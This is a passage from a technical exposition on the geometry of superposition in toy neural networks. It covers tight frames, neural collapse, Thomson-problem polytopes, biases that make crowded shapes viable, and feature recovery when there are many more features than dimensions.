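where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. Sparse features have a high kurtosis. If a feature is zero except with probability p, when it takes one of two opposite values, then k = 1/p. Scherlis and colleagues show that features share dimensions only if k is above 3, which in this example means that p is below 1/3.

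The second sum is the frame potential without its diagonal terms. If all the features are equally important, every tight frame of the right length has the same loss, including two digons and four lines 45 degrees apart. This fits the single large, irregular block of features that forms in their model.

An ETF is the best arrangement when the penalty grows faster than the square of the overlap. With the cube activation, the penalty for an overlap t is proportional to t⁶. For four unit vectors in the plane, the sum of t⁶ over all ordered pairs is 4 for two digons and 1 for the lines 45 degrees apart. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the sum of squared overlaps can't fall below n(n − m)/m, and for a given sum of squares, the sum of sixth powers is lowest when all the overlaps are equal in size. Where a real ETF exists, it therefore has the least interference of any set of n unit vectors under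 this penalty.

The sign of a false reading also doesn't matter when the readout is linear. Researchers often measure a feature in a language model by taking the inner product of the activation vector with some direction, with no ReLU afterwards, so a false reading of −0.3 is as far from zero as one of 0.3. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) considers any linear readout scaled so that each feature's own reading is correct. The average squared false reading is then at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound. If each feature's readout direction is its own unit vector, every tight frame reaches this lower bound, whether or not it is equiangular.

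A result close to the floor is weak evidence of a well-organized network, because random vectors come close too. Borobia and colleagues find that with the best readout for a given set of vectors, the distance from the floor depends only on how uneven the leverage scores are. Their random sets came within 0.05 percent of the floor. Forty released decoder matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, were all farther away, by 0.55 to 20 percent. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialized model ended up within 0.65 percent, so the extra distance seems to come from what the real models had learned. These measurements don't support the idea that trained models arrange features more evenly than chance, and they can't distinguish an ETF from any other tight frame.

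### Neural collapse

Simplex ETFs appear in another well-known result about neural networks, for a different reason. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers stopped making errors on the training data. The last layer's activations for each class gathered around a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means formed a simplex ETF, and so did the classifier's weight vectors. They named this neural collapse.

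*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses a simplified model to show how the simplex arises. The activation vector h for each training example is a free parameter, and the outputs Wᵀh + b should be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For three classes, the columns of W can be unit vectors pointing from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. If h is 2/3 of the correct class's column and every bias is 1/3, the correct output is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and the other two are −1/3 + 1/3 = 0.

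The negative inner products are useful here too, but a positive bias cancels them, whereas in the toy model the ReLU removes them. A bias can only cancel wrong outputs that are all equal, so the angles must be equal, while the ReLU sets any negative value to zero. In the linear model with c classes, WᵀH must equal the identity matrix minus a matrix of rank 1, where H has one activation vector per class. Its rank is at least c − 1, so the linear model can fit at most m + 1 classes perfectly in m dimensions, while the toy model can store 2m features with no one-active loss. The inputs also differ, since a training image belongs to one class but may activate several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* treats neural collapse and superposition as distinct phenomena.

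With more than m + 1 classes, a simplex no longer fits. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that the weight vectors of classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss in this case spread out in a way that maximizes the smallest margin between any one class and all the rest. They proved this for a simplified model under certain conditions on the numbers of classes and dimensions.

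This margin depends on signs. For four classes in a plane, each corner of a square is at a distance of 1 from the triangle formed by the other three. If the vectors instead lie along the best four lines, at least two of them are 45 degrees apart, which puts them only 0.77 from each other. A classifier with four classes and two dimensions should therefore learn two opposite pairs, as the toy model does. The correct class only needs the highest score, so a strongly negative score for a wrong class does no harm.

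## Pentagons, antiprisms and the Thomson problem

A network that stores more than 2m features must give some pairs positive inner products. Theorems about right and obtuse angles no longer determine which arrangement is best, so we have to compare the interference each one causes. Among the shapes in the plot for 400 identical features, only the pentagon and the square antiprism have more than 2m features. Elhage and colleagues took the antiprism as a clue because it is best known in chemistry as a solution of the Thomson problem.

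### The Thomson problem and its solutions

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked which positions of N electrons on a sphere minimize the sum of the inverse distances between pairs. Numerical searches found the answers for small N long ago, but a search can't prove that no better arrangement exists, and some of the proofs are recent.

The Thomson problem is trivial for two points and an easy exercise for three. Yudin's bounds cover four and six points. *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem* (Schwartz, 2010) proves the five-point case with computer assistance. *Divide and Conquer* (Schwartz, 2023), which covers a wider range of repulsive forces, calls the five-point case "notoriously intractable".

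Hung Tran of Vals AI claimed a machine-checked proof for seven points in September 2026. Shen (2026), in *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson*, gives another proof, which turns an earlier numerical certificate into an exact result. Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere*, settled the eight-point case with a computer-assisted proof that they verified in the proof checker Lean. They credit the main ideas to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model.

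| Points | Solution | Coulomb energy | Proof | ReLU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Digon | 0.500 | Elementary | 0 |
| 3 | Equilateral triangle | 1.732 | Elementary | 0 |
| 4 | Tetrahedron | 3.674 | Without a computer | 0 |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid | 6.475 | Computer-assisted, 2010 | 0 |
| 6 | Octahedron | 9.985 | Without a computer | 0 |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid | 14.453 | Preprint, 2026 | 0.318 |
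| 8 | Square antiprism | 19.675 | Computer-assisted, 2026 | 0.682 |

The last column is for unit vectors with zero biases. The Thomson solutions for up to six points have zero ReLU energy, but many other arrangements of five points do too, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that the two problems are alike. Seven and eight points are a better test.

### Universal optimality

For some numbers of points, the best arrangement depends on how quickly the repulsion weakens with distance. Schwartz found that if a pair at distance r has energy 1/rˢ, five points form a triangular bipyramid for s up to about 15.05 and a square pyramid just beyond that. Four points form a regular tetrahedron for every s.

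*Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres* (Cohn and Kumar, 2007) called arrangements like the tetrahedron "universally optimal". An arrangement is universally optimal if it minimizes the total energy for every completely monotonic function f, where f gives the energy of a pair of points in terms of their squared distance. A function is completely monotonic if it is never negative, its first derivative is never positive, its second is never negative, and so on with alternating signs. All inverse powers are completely monotonic.

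Universally optimal arrangements are rare. According to *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, the only ones in three dimensions are a single point, the digon, the triangle, the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron, so the cube and the square antiprism are not universally optimal.

The same work gives a test for universal optimality that Cohn and Kumar proved. An arrangement with only k different distances between its points is universally optimal if every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. A regular pentagon has two distances, so the test requires its averages to match those over the circle up to degree 3. They match up to degree 4, so the pentagon is universally optimal in the plane.

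The ReLU energy is not a completely monotonic function of squared distance, so this result does not explain the pentagon. The squared distance between two unit vectors with inner product t is 2 − 2t, so complete monotonicity in the squared distance means that no derivative with respect to t is ever negative, a property called absolute monotonicity. An absolutely monotonic function is analytic, so if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere. The ReLU cost of a pair, max(0, t)²/3, is zero for every negative t but not for positive t. A negative bias only lengthens the interval where the cost is zero.

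We don't need the theorem to show that the digon, triangle, tetrahedron and octahedron minimize the ReLU energy, because their energy is zero, the lowest possible value. For the more crowded shapes, the theorem proves nothing about the toy model, so we have to calculate.

Kryvonos and colleagues found completely monotonic energies for eight points that no square antiprism minimizes. This disproves Cohn and Woo's conjecture that every such energy is minimized by some square antiprism, with a height that depends on the energy. Kryvonos and colleagues also proved that the conjecture holds for the Coulomb and logarithmic energies, and they have a computer-assisted argument for all the inverse powers.

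Arrangements of more points can have many more adjustable parameters than a single height. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016) reports that the best known arrangement of 43 points has 21 adjustable parameters that vary with the energy, while the best known arrangement of 44 points has only one.

### Polygons in the plane

In two dimensions we can calculate the one-active loss exactly. The totals below are sums over all features, so ignoring a feature adds 1/3.

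With unit vectors and zero biases, a pentagon has a loss of 0.318, only slightly less than the 0.333 for two digons with the fifth feature ignored. Each corner of a hexagon has two neighbours with inner product 1/2, so a hexagon has a loss of 12 × 0.25/3 = 1.00, much more than the 0.652 for a pentagon with one feature ignored. By these figures, a network should never store six features in a plane.

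The biases reverse that conclusion. Suppose all features have the same squared length s and the same negative bias b, and let β = −b/s. If a feature is active with value x, its own output is s · max(0, x − β), so β is the value below which the network loses it. The false output on another feature is s · max(0, tx − β), where t is now the inner product of the two unit directions. Averaging the squared errors over x gives a loss per feature of

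1/3 − 2sP + s²Q

where

P = 1/3 − β/2 + β³/6

Q = (1 − β)³/3 + Σ (t − β)³/(3t)

and the sum runs over the other features whose t is larger than β. The best squared length is s = P/Q, which leaves a loss of

1/3 − P²/Q

and only β to adjust.

Even roughly chosen settings make the hexagon viable. With a squared length of 1.5 and a bias of −0.5, the error of each active feature is 0.037 and its two neighbours together add 0.014, for a total of 0.306 over the six features. The best settings, which Chen and colleagues found, lower this total to 0.289.

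| Features | Arrangement | Unit vectors, zero biases | Best lengths and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Square, one ignored | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | Pentagon | 0.318 | 0.079 |
| 6 | Square, two ignored | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 6 | Pentagon, one ignored | 0.652 | 0.412 |
| 6 | Hexagon | 1.000 | 0.289 |
| 7 | Hexagon, one ignored | 1.333 | 0.622 |
| 7 | Heptagon | 1.814 | 0.583 |
| 8 | Heptagon, one ignored | 2.147 | 0.916 |
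| 8 | Octagon | 2.667 | 0.924 |

The biases do not help the square and barely help with an ignored feature. In Chen and colleagues' data, every input has exactly one active feature. A bias of 1/12 on the ignored feature then lowers the pentagon's total from 0.412 to 0.371, which is still above the hexagon's. In the original toy model, even that small reduction disappears in the sparse limit, because most inputs are blank and a positive bias produces a false output on each of them.

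Each extra feature adds more to the loss than the one before. Going from a square to a pentagon adds 0.079, the sixth feature adds 0.210 and the seventh adds 0.294. The eighth would add 0.341, slightly more than the 1/3 from ignoring it, so the heptagon is the largest regular polygon worth storing in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the octagon is also a stationary point of this loss, so a stationary point need not minimize it.

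A pentagon stays flat only when its points cannot move into another dimension. *Newton Algorithm on Constraint Manifolds and the 5-electron Thomson problem* (2016) finds that five electrons in a regular pentagon around the equator are at a saddle point of the Coulomb energy, with two independent directions that lower it. Neighbouring electrons can move farther apart by shifting to opposite sides of the equator. The same movement lowers the ReLU energy, so we should expect pentagons only in networks where other features already occupy the remaining dimensions.

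### Seven features in three dimensions

The digon in a pentagonal bipyramid adds nothing to the one-active loss, so seven features cost the same as the pentagon alone.

Shen proved that seven particles also form a pentagonal bipyramid under the Lennard-Jones force, which attracts particles at long range and repels them at short range. This bipyramid is flatter than the one on the sphere but has the same fivefold symmetry. Shen concludes that the two arrangements share a geometric principle that is "not tied to either interaction".

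This principle does not seem to hold for the toy model's loss once the biases are free. In the best spherical code for seven points, one point is at the north pole, three are about 12 degrees above the equator, and three are farther south, below the gaps between the upper three. The largest inner product between any two points is 0.210, and each point has this inner product with three or four others.

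| Seven features in three dimensions | Unit vectors, zero biases | Best lengths and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Octahedron, one ignored | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | 0.318 | 0.079 |
| Best spherical code | 0.353 | 0.055 |

At zero bias the bipyramid is better, since it has only ten positive inner products, counting each pair in both directions, while the spherical code has 24. But the code's positive inner products are smaller (0.210 instead of 0.309), so a weaker bias can remove nearly all of the false output and do less damage to the active features. The figure of 0.055 is for a single length and bias shared by all seven features, and separate settings could only lower it.

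So the one-active loss can't explain why a network would keep a pentagon and a digon separate. Inputs with two active features might explain it, as they explain why networks form digons rather than triangles. Or gradient descent might reach the bipyramid first and stay there.

### The square antiprism

Let a be the squared height of each corner of the antiprism above or below the plane midway between the two squares. With unit vectors, every corner has the following inner products with the other seven:

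| Other corner | How many | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Next to it in the same square | 2 | a |
| Opposite it in the same square | 1 | 2a − 1 |
| Nearer corners of the other square | 2 | (1 − a)/√2 − a |
| Farther corners of the other square | 2 | −(1 − a)/√2 − a |

The frame operator has eigenvalue 8a along the axis and 4(1 − a) across it, which gives

D = 1 / (8a² + 4(1 − a)²)

The two eigenvalues are equal when a = 1/3, and D is then exactly 3/8.

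Untwisting the antiprism at this height gives a cube, which has the same frame operator and dimensionality but a higher ReLU energy. Each corner of the cube has three neighbours with inner product 1/3, so its squared positive overlaps sum to 0.333. Twisting replaces the neighbour directly above or below with two corners at inner product 0.138, which lowers the sum to 0.260. The ReLU energy is quadratic in the overlaps, so these two together contribute less than the single overlap of 1/3 they replace.

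The relative energy gap between the cube and the best antiprism is much larger for the ReLU energy than in the Thomson problem. The cube's Coulomb energy is 19.741, only 0.3 percent above the minimum, while its ReLU energy of 0.889 is 30 percent above the best antiprism's.

As with the hexagon, storing eight features in three dimensions is worthwhile only because of the biases. At zero bias the best antiprism has a loss of 0.681, higher than the 0.652 for a pentagonal bipyramid with one feature ignored. With the best lengths and biases, the antiprism's loss is 0.102, compared with 0.412 for the bipyramid, 0.166 for the cube and 0.289 for a hexagon with a digon at right angles. These comparisons don't prove that the antiprism is the best arrangement of eight features, since there may be a better one that nobody has tried.

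The best height also depends on what we minimize:

| Antiprism | Distance between squares | D | ReLU energy | Loss with best lengths and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges equal | 1.022 | 0.366 | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Lowest one-active loss | 1.037 | 0.368 | 0.714 | 0.102 |
| Lowest ReLU energy | 1.111 | 0.374 | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Lowest Coulomb energy | 1.121 | 0.374 | 0.682 | 0.131 |
| Tight frame | 1.155 | 0.375 | 0.694 | 0.150 |

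The square antiprism with equal edges is uniform and is also the best spherical code for eight points. With biases fixed at zero, the toy model's best antiprism is almost the same as the solution to the Thomson problem. Allowing nonzero biases makes the best antiprism flatter, so that it nearly matches the spherical code, for the same reason that the spherical code does best for seven points.

Elhage and colleagues' plot has a line at 3/8. If the features' dimensionalities really are 0.375, or even 0.374, then the antiprisms in trained networks are taller than both the uniform polytope and the shape with the lowest one-active loss. The loss on inputs with several active features could explain this, because it penalizes overlaps of both signs and so favours a shape closer to a tight frame. But the dimensionalities in the table vary by only about 2 percent, so the inner products would be a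 better test. The overlap between nearest corners of opposite squares nearly doubles, from 0.138 in the tallest of these shapes to 0.261 in the flattest.

If the flatter shape forms, its eight dimensionalities add up to 2.95 instead of 3. Ivanov and colleagues measured a similar small shortfall at high sparsity, and antiprisms could account for part of it. In that case, their description of tight frames as stable fixed points of training would not apply exactly to the antiprism.

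### Crowded shapes that do not appear

A network with 30 dimensions can choose how to divide them among groups of features. When features are plentiful, a useful measure of each shape is how much loss it avoids per dimension, compared with ignoring all its features. In the one-active limit, with the best lengths and biases, the figures are:

| Group | Features per dimension | Loss avoided per dimension |
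|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 1.33 | 0.444 |
| Triangle | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| Digon | 2.00 | 0.667 |
| Pentagon | 2.50 | 0.794 |
| Square antiprism | 2.67 | 0.855 |
| Hexagon | 3.00 | 0.855 |
| Heptagon | 3.50 | 0.875 |
| Icosahedron | 4.00 | 1.156 |

The upper part of the table, but not the lower, agrees with the experiments, in which pentagons and antiprisms replace digons as the data become sparser. If only the one-active loss mattered, networks would form icosahedra, or something even more crowded, instead of pentagons and antiprisms. But Elhage and colleagues report no line at 1/4, where the icosahedron would be, or at 1/3, where the hexagon would be.

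The likely reason is that their data were not sparse enough for the one-active limit to hold in such large groups. At a density of 0.05, when one feature in a digon is active, there is a 5 percent chance that its partner is too. The chance that at least one other feature is active rises to 19 percent in a pentagon, 30 percent in an antiprism and 43 percent in an icosahedron.

The collisions are also more damaging, because crowded shapes need longer vectors. In the best hexagon, a feature active at full strength lowers the input to the opposite feature's ReLU by 1.74, compared with 1 in a digon. The pentagon and the antiprism are therefore probably compromises at intermediate densities. The one-active loss can be used to rank arrangements of a fixed number of features, but not to predict how many features a group will have.

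### Which arrangement training reaches

Even if we could calculate the loss completely, we wouldn't know whether gradient descent finds the minimum. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionalities of individual features in a network that ended up with all its features in digons. Some features jumped abruptly from one value to another and swapped places, rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps.

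*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a network with three hidden dimensions, few enough to watch the shapes form during training. The network was trained on six features in two sets of three, where the features in a set were always active together. In the main run described, the feature vectors passed through an antiprism, with triangular rather than square ends, on the way to an octahedron. Other runs took different routes, with some going into the antiprism from the start and others forming opposite pairs. The octahedron appeared to be a strong attractor, but the correlations in the data may have helped produce it, so the experiment is weak evidence about independent features.

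Models were much harder to fit in two dimensions than in three. To get clean pentagons, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. Their regular pentagons are therefore evidence about the best solutions training can find, and a typical run may reach a worse one.

Chen and colleagues studied these worse solutions for six features in two dimensions. They classified the stationary points by the number of corners of the polygon and the number of ignored features with a positive bias. For squares, they also used the number of dead corners, whose bias is so negative that the output is always zero. This gave 18 families, which account for the plateaus in the training loss.

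They also measured the complexity of each solution with the local learning coefficient, which in the simplest cases is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The coefficient is 7 for a pentagon with one ignored feature and 8.5 for a hexagon. The difference is 1.5 because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free: the two coordinates of the sixth vector and its bias.

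The coefficient matters for Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given N training examples. The most probable type of solution is the one with the lowest sum of three terms: N times its loss, its coefficient times log N, and a constant. As N grows, the balance therefore shifts from simple solutions to accurate ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that the hexagon should overtake the pentagon at N ≈ 601. When they sampled from the distribution, the change came between 600 and 700 examples.

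Gradient descent behaved differently. As training went on, losses fell and estimated complexity rose. Runs moved from squares with dead corners to squares with fewer of them, and some moved from a square to a pentagon. No run went on to the hexagon, although the training sets had 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian calculation to favour it. Chen and colleagues started one set of runs close to a square to see more transitions, but most of those runs had no transitions. The order of the shapes in these experiments may therefore differ from the order after an ordinary random start.

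Gradient descent can get stuck at the pentagon because of the sixth feature. If that feature's bias is negative and its vector is short enough, it never produces an output or disturbs the other features, so small changes to the vector don't affect the loss and its gradient is zero.

If the feature's bias is positive, at its best value of 1/12, lengthening its vector slightly from zero raises the loss. A small squared length s reduces the feature's own error by about 0.58s. But the positive bias keeps the output above zero, so the ReLU does not remove negative interference, and the five other features together add an error of about 1.14s. Reaching the hexagon's lower loss requires several vectors and biases to change together.

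Local minima may matter less in large networks. Guo and colleagues repeated several of their experiments with 10,000 features from ten random starts each. The final loss and the fraction of features stored varied too little between runs to show up on their plots, and longer training changed nothing. This is good evidence that the loss of a large network is predictable, but it doesn't show that training finds the lowest possible loss, since all ten runs could stop at equally imperfect arrangements. The ten networks may also have formed different shapes, because different mixtures of groups can have nearly the same loss.

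## Many more features than dimensions

Arranging features in small, mutually orthogonal groups works for a network that stores two or three features per dimension, but not for one that stores ten. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the lower bound on the frame potential implies that each feature's squared inner products with the others sum to at least n/m − 1 on average, which is 9 at ten features per dimension. Since no squared inner product exceeds 1, features must overlap with at least nine others on average. This sum can exceed 1 for a feature only if some pair of features in the arrangement interferes positively (has a positive inner product). The important properties are then the sizes of the overlaps, how their signs are divided, and how they add up when many features are active.

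### Overlaps of random directions

Random directions are the natural baseline. Suppose u is a fixed unit vector in m dimensions and v is a random one. The squares of v's coordinates along any m perpendicular axes add up to 1, and the axes are all equivalent, so each square averages 1/m. Since u can be one of these axes, (u · v)² averages 1/m, and a typical overlap is about 1/√m.

Overlaps much larger than this are rare. The chance that an overlap exceeds s in size is at most 2 exp(−ms²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above s is at most n² exp(−ms²/2), which falls to 1 at

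s = 2√(log n / m)

where log is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this gives 0.19, and the largest overlap is usually near 0.18. A hundred times as many features would raise the formula's value only to 0.24.

The next table compares random vectors with the Welch bound, the lowest possible coherence, and with a deliberately bad arrangement that puts five features at each end of 1,000 perpendicular lines.

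| 10,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions | Root-mean-square overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Random directions | 0.032 | about 0.18 |
| Five features at each end of 1,000 perpendicular lines | 0.030 | 1 |

Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap within about 5 percent of the lowest possible, but their largest overlap is six times the Welch bound. The third arrangement is a tight frame and has the lowest possible root-mean-square overlap, yet the network cannot tell apart the five features at the end of a line. A low root-mean-square overlap is therefore easy to get, but it does not guarantee that the largest overlap is small or that the network can tell features apart.

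Negative biases are essential here. With zero biases, random directions have a ReLU energy of about n²/(6m), or 16,667 in this example, which is five times the loss from ignoring every feature. Lengthening the vectors and setting the biases just low enough to cancel the largest overlap c reduces the one-active loss to c²/3 per feature, as for the icosahedron, or about 100 in total. In the sparse limit, even random directions therefore do much better than storing 2,000 features as digons and ignoring the other 8,000, which has a one-active loss of 2,667.

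### Recovering which features are active

With k features active, each inactive output receives a sum of k overlaps. For random directions the signs are mixed, so the sum grows like a random walk, to about √(k/m). The network can still detect the active features if the noise on every one of the n outputs stays well below the signal of 1.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* turns this into theorems about support recovery. The features are either on or off, and the network succeeds on an input if its positive outputs are exactly the active features. In the random version, each feature is on independently with probability p, and the biases are

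bᵢ = −|wᵢ|²/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} wᵢ · wⱼ

The value that reaches the ReLU is then

|wᵢ|²(xᵢ − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ)(xⱼ − p)

The first term is half the squared length of wᵢ, positive if the feature is on and negative if it is off. The second is noise with mean zero, and the output is right whenever the noise is smaller than the first term. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of many small independent terms strays from its mean, bounds the chance of a failure on each output. Adding these chances over all n outputs gives the theorem. For a tight frame of unit vectors with coherence μ, the network recovers the whole support with probability at least 1 − ε if the expected number of active features is at most

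m × [1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

If μ is much smaller than 1/log n, this is of order m/log n.

The theorem gets the scaling right but is very conservative at moderate sizes. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 1 percent chance of failure, the bracket is positive only if μ is below 0.052. Random directions have a coherence of 0.18, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Even if the coherence equalled the Welch bound, the theorem would cover only 3.6 active features on average.

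Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, found the exact first-order threshold for random directions. They drew the coordinates of each feature vector from a bell curve and chose the k active features at random. With the cutoff at the midpoint, 1/2, recovering all the features requires

m ≈ 8k log(n − k)

The 8 is the same as in the theorem, so the theorem's main term is sharp for this choice of bias. The best common bias lowers the requirement to

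m ≈ k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the two formulas allow about 13 and 21 active features. These figures are rough because both formulas are exact only in the limit of large networks.

The cutoff should be above the midpoint of 1/2 because inactive features far outnumber active ones, and the most extreme of thousands of false readings is larger than the most extreme error among a few active features. When k is tiny compared with n, raising the cutoff reduces the number of dimensions needed by a factor approaching four, to about 2k log n. Li and colleagues point out that this equals the leading-order requirement of the Lasso, a standard method that finds sparse solutions by solving an optimization problem for every input. In that regime, to leading order, a single ReLU layer with a well-chosen bias needs no more dimensions than the Lasso to find the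 active features.

Most of their work is about computing with stored features, for example finding which pairs of features are both active. Computing every such pair directly from h takes more dimensions than recovering the features. If n = k⁴, recovering the features takes about 18k log k dimensions and computing the pairs takes about 50k log k.

For pairs, the threshold also depends on whether success means a high chance of an error-free trial or a low expected number of errors. In one simulated case with a midpoint bias, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is so high because a very rare trial with one unusually large reading produces errors in an enormous number of pairs. For recovering single features, both definitions give the same threshold.

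### Guarantees for every set of active features

When many features are active at random, their overlaps with one output are unlikely to all have the same sign. An adversary could choose features whose overlaps do, and the interference would then grow in proportion to k, the number of active features, instead of √k.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an exact test for this worst case. Some choice of biases recovers every set of up to k active features if and only if, for each feature i,

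(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < |wᵢ|²

The k largest positive overlaps produce feature i's highest possible reading when it is off, and the k − 1 largest negative overlaps produce its lowest possible reading when it is on. A bias can separate the two cases only if the lowest reading when the feature is on exceeds the highest reading when it is off.

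A digon passes the test for k = 1, a triangle for k = 2 and a tetrahedron for k = 3. A network made of digons passes only for k = 1, however many dimensions it has, because the two features of a digon may be active together.

For Gaussian random vectors, the paper proves that the network can handle every set of up to order √(m/log n) active features. An ETF improves this to order √m. Both are far below m/log n in a wide network. But with ten features per dimension and a 1 percent chance of failure, the random-support theorem guarantees more active features than the worst-case result for an ETF only when m exceeds about 8,000.

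### Fifty features in 25 dimensions

The ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions makes the worst case easy to calculate, because every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, the reading of an inactive feature is at most 3/7 and the reading of an active feature is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so any cutoff between these values recovers all three. With four active, an inactive feature can reach 4/7 and an active one can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so a cutoff is guaranteed to work only for up to three active features.

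If all the overlaps were negative, the guarantee would extend to seven active features. An inactive feature would never have a positive reading, and an active one would keep at least 1 − 6/7 = 1/7. Mixed signs roughly halve the guarantee, because the adversary can use positive overlaps to raise one reading and negative overlaps to lower another. For any real ETF larger than a simplex, the paper proves that the largest guaranteed k is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋.

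We can't make nearly all the overlaps negative by reversing some of the vectors, because of the same count that rules out many real ETFs. In this ETF, if we reverse vectors so that all of feature i's inner products are positive, each of the other features must have exactly 24 negative inner products.

Suppose that two features, i and j, each start with fewer than 12 negative inner products, and that their inner product with each other is positive. Making all of i's inner products positive reverses at most 11 vectors. This changes at most 11 of j's signs, which leaves j with at most 22 negative inner products instead of the required 24. The other cases lead to similar contradictions, so at most one feature in the ETF can have fewer than 12 inner products of either sign. The adversary needs only four positive and three negative inner products.

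The paper's illustration with six active features, twice the guaranteed number, uses this ETF with a cutoff of 6/7. An active feature exceeds the cutoff if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive. All six features in the illustration meet this condition, but most sets of six would not. If the signs were independent, with 21 in every 49 positive as in this ETF, only about one in fifty sets of six would pass.

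### What support recovery leaves out

The toy model's loss depends on the values of the features, while support recovery depends only on which outputs are positive. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* has a second version of the random-support theorem, which guarantees that every output is within δ of the correct 0 or 1, but its main term is multiplied by δ². Requiring errors below 0.1 therefore reduces the guaranteed number of active features at least a hundredfold.

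One wrong output also counts as a complete failure in support recovery, whereas squared error averages over outputs and inputs, so the two can rank arrangements differently. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the ETF guarantees recovery of any three active features, while 25 digons guarantee recovery of only one. But when only one feature is active, the digons have no loss and the ETF does. A network trained on squared error may also ignore some features, which support recovery never allows. The theorems establish what a given set of vectors can do, so they don't predict which vectors training will produce.

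### Large networks with identical features

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied squared error directly, with up to 8,192 identical, independent features. Their networks use separate matrices to compress and recover the input, so the product of these matrices replaces the Gram matrix.

In large networks, the individual entries of this product looked like noise, but their statistics were very regular. In an example with 512 features and a density of 0.045, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18. Without interference, the output would be exactly right for a feature value of about 0.62, too low for smaller values and too high for larger ones. Length and bias compensate for each other in the same way in the pentagon.

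Cowsik and colleagues also checked whether a few large overlaps dominated the interference on any output. They divided the sum of the cubed absolute values of the overlaps by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 for a feature in a digon and 0.71 for one in a triangle, and it would be about 0.02 for 8,192 features with random overlaps. In the trained networks it fell towards zero as n grew, so the distribution of the interference on each output approached a bell curve.

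If the interference is a bell curve, the loss depends on only three numbers: the diagonal entry, the bias and the variance of the noise. Training can set the first two freely, but the variance relative to the signal is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature's value, and the second is the minimum sum of squared overlaps. Equality holds only if the product matrix is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which makes the feature vectors a tight frame.

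To test whether anything else mattered, Cowsik and colleagues built weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. They kept m of its n rows and tuned only the diagonal entry and the bias. The resulting weights have a visible pattern that the trained weights lack, but their loss was essentially the same.

The hand-built weights are optimal only among arrangements that spread out interference. With two features per dimension, digons also reach the minimum variance, but with a lower loss. In a digon, all of a feature's interference comes from one partner, which is usually inactive, so the loss is about p²/6 per feature. If the same variance is spread over hundreds of overlaps, nearly every active feature has a small error. Since the variance is about p/3 and a feature is active with probability p, the loss is then about p²/3 per feature, even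 before counting false outputs. A large network that matches the hand-built weights at this ratio and a low density therefore has a higher loss than digons would give. With ten features per dimension, features can no longer be paired this way.

Cowsik and colleagues show that, for sparse data, the loss per feature is of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors, once m/n is much larger than p. Replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on one output at a time can't improve this by more than logarithmic factors. Most of the remaining error is in the features' values, so an analysis of support recovery, which concerns only which features are active, doesn't account for most of the loss.

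### When the network stores every feature

Spreading the interference over all the features is worthwhile only if the network is wide enough. Guo and colleagues compared the loss from storing a feature, which falls as m grows, with the loss from ignoring it, which doesn't depend on m. If E is the average number of active features, the two are comparable when m is of order

E log(n/E)

The network stores only some of the identical features below this critical width and all of them above it. In experiments with 10,000 features, the transition moved with E as predicted.

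Guo and colleagues model the interference as Gaussian, with a variance taken from the Welch bound. Their calculation correctly predicts the fraction of features stored and the trend of the loss without specifying any shapes. They acknowledge that the approximation discards the fine structure of the vectors. It therefore can't show whether the stored features in a narrow network form digons or a less orderly arrangement.

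The original experiment had 400 features at a density of 0.05, so E is 20 and E log(n/E) is about 60, compared with the network's 30 dimensions. The formula's constant factor is uncertain, but a network of this size should be somewhere near the transition, so it is not surprising that Elhage and colleagues saw ignored features alongside the polytopes.

The same combination of k and log n appears in the support-recovery results. Guo and colleagues suggest that a trained network stops storing all the features at roughly the width where a single thresholding step can no longer decode them all.

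### Overlaps in language models

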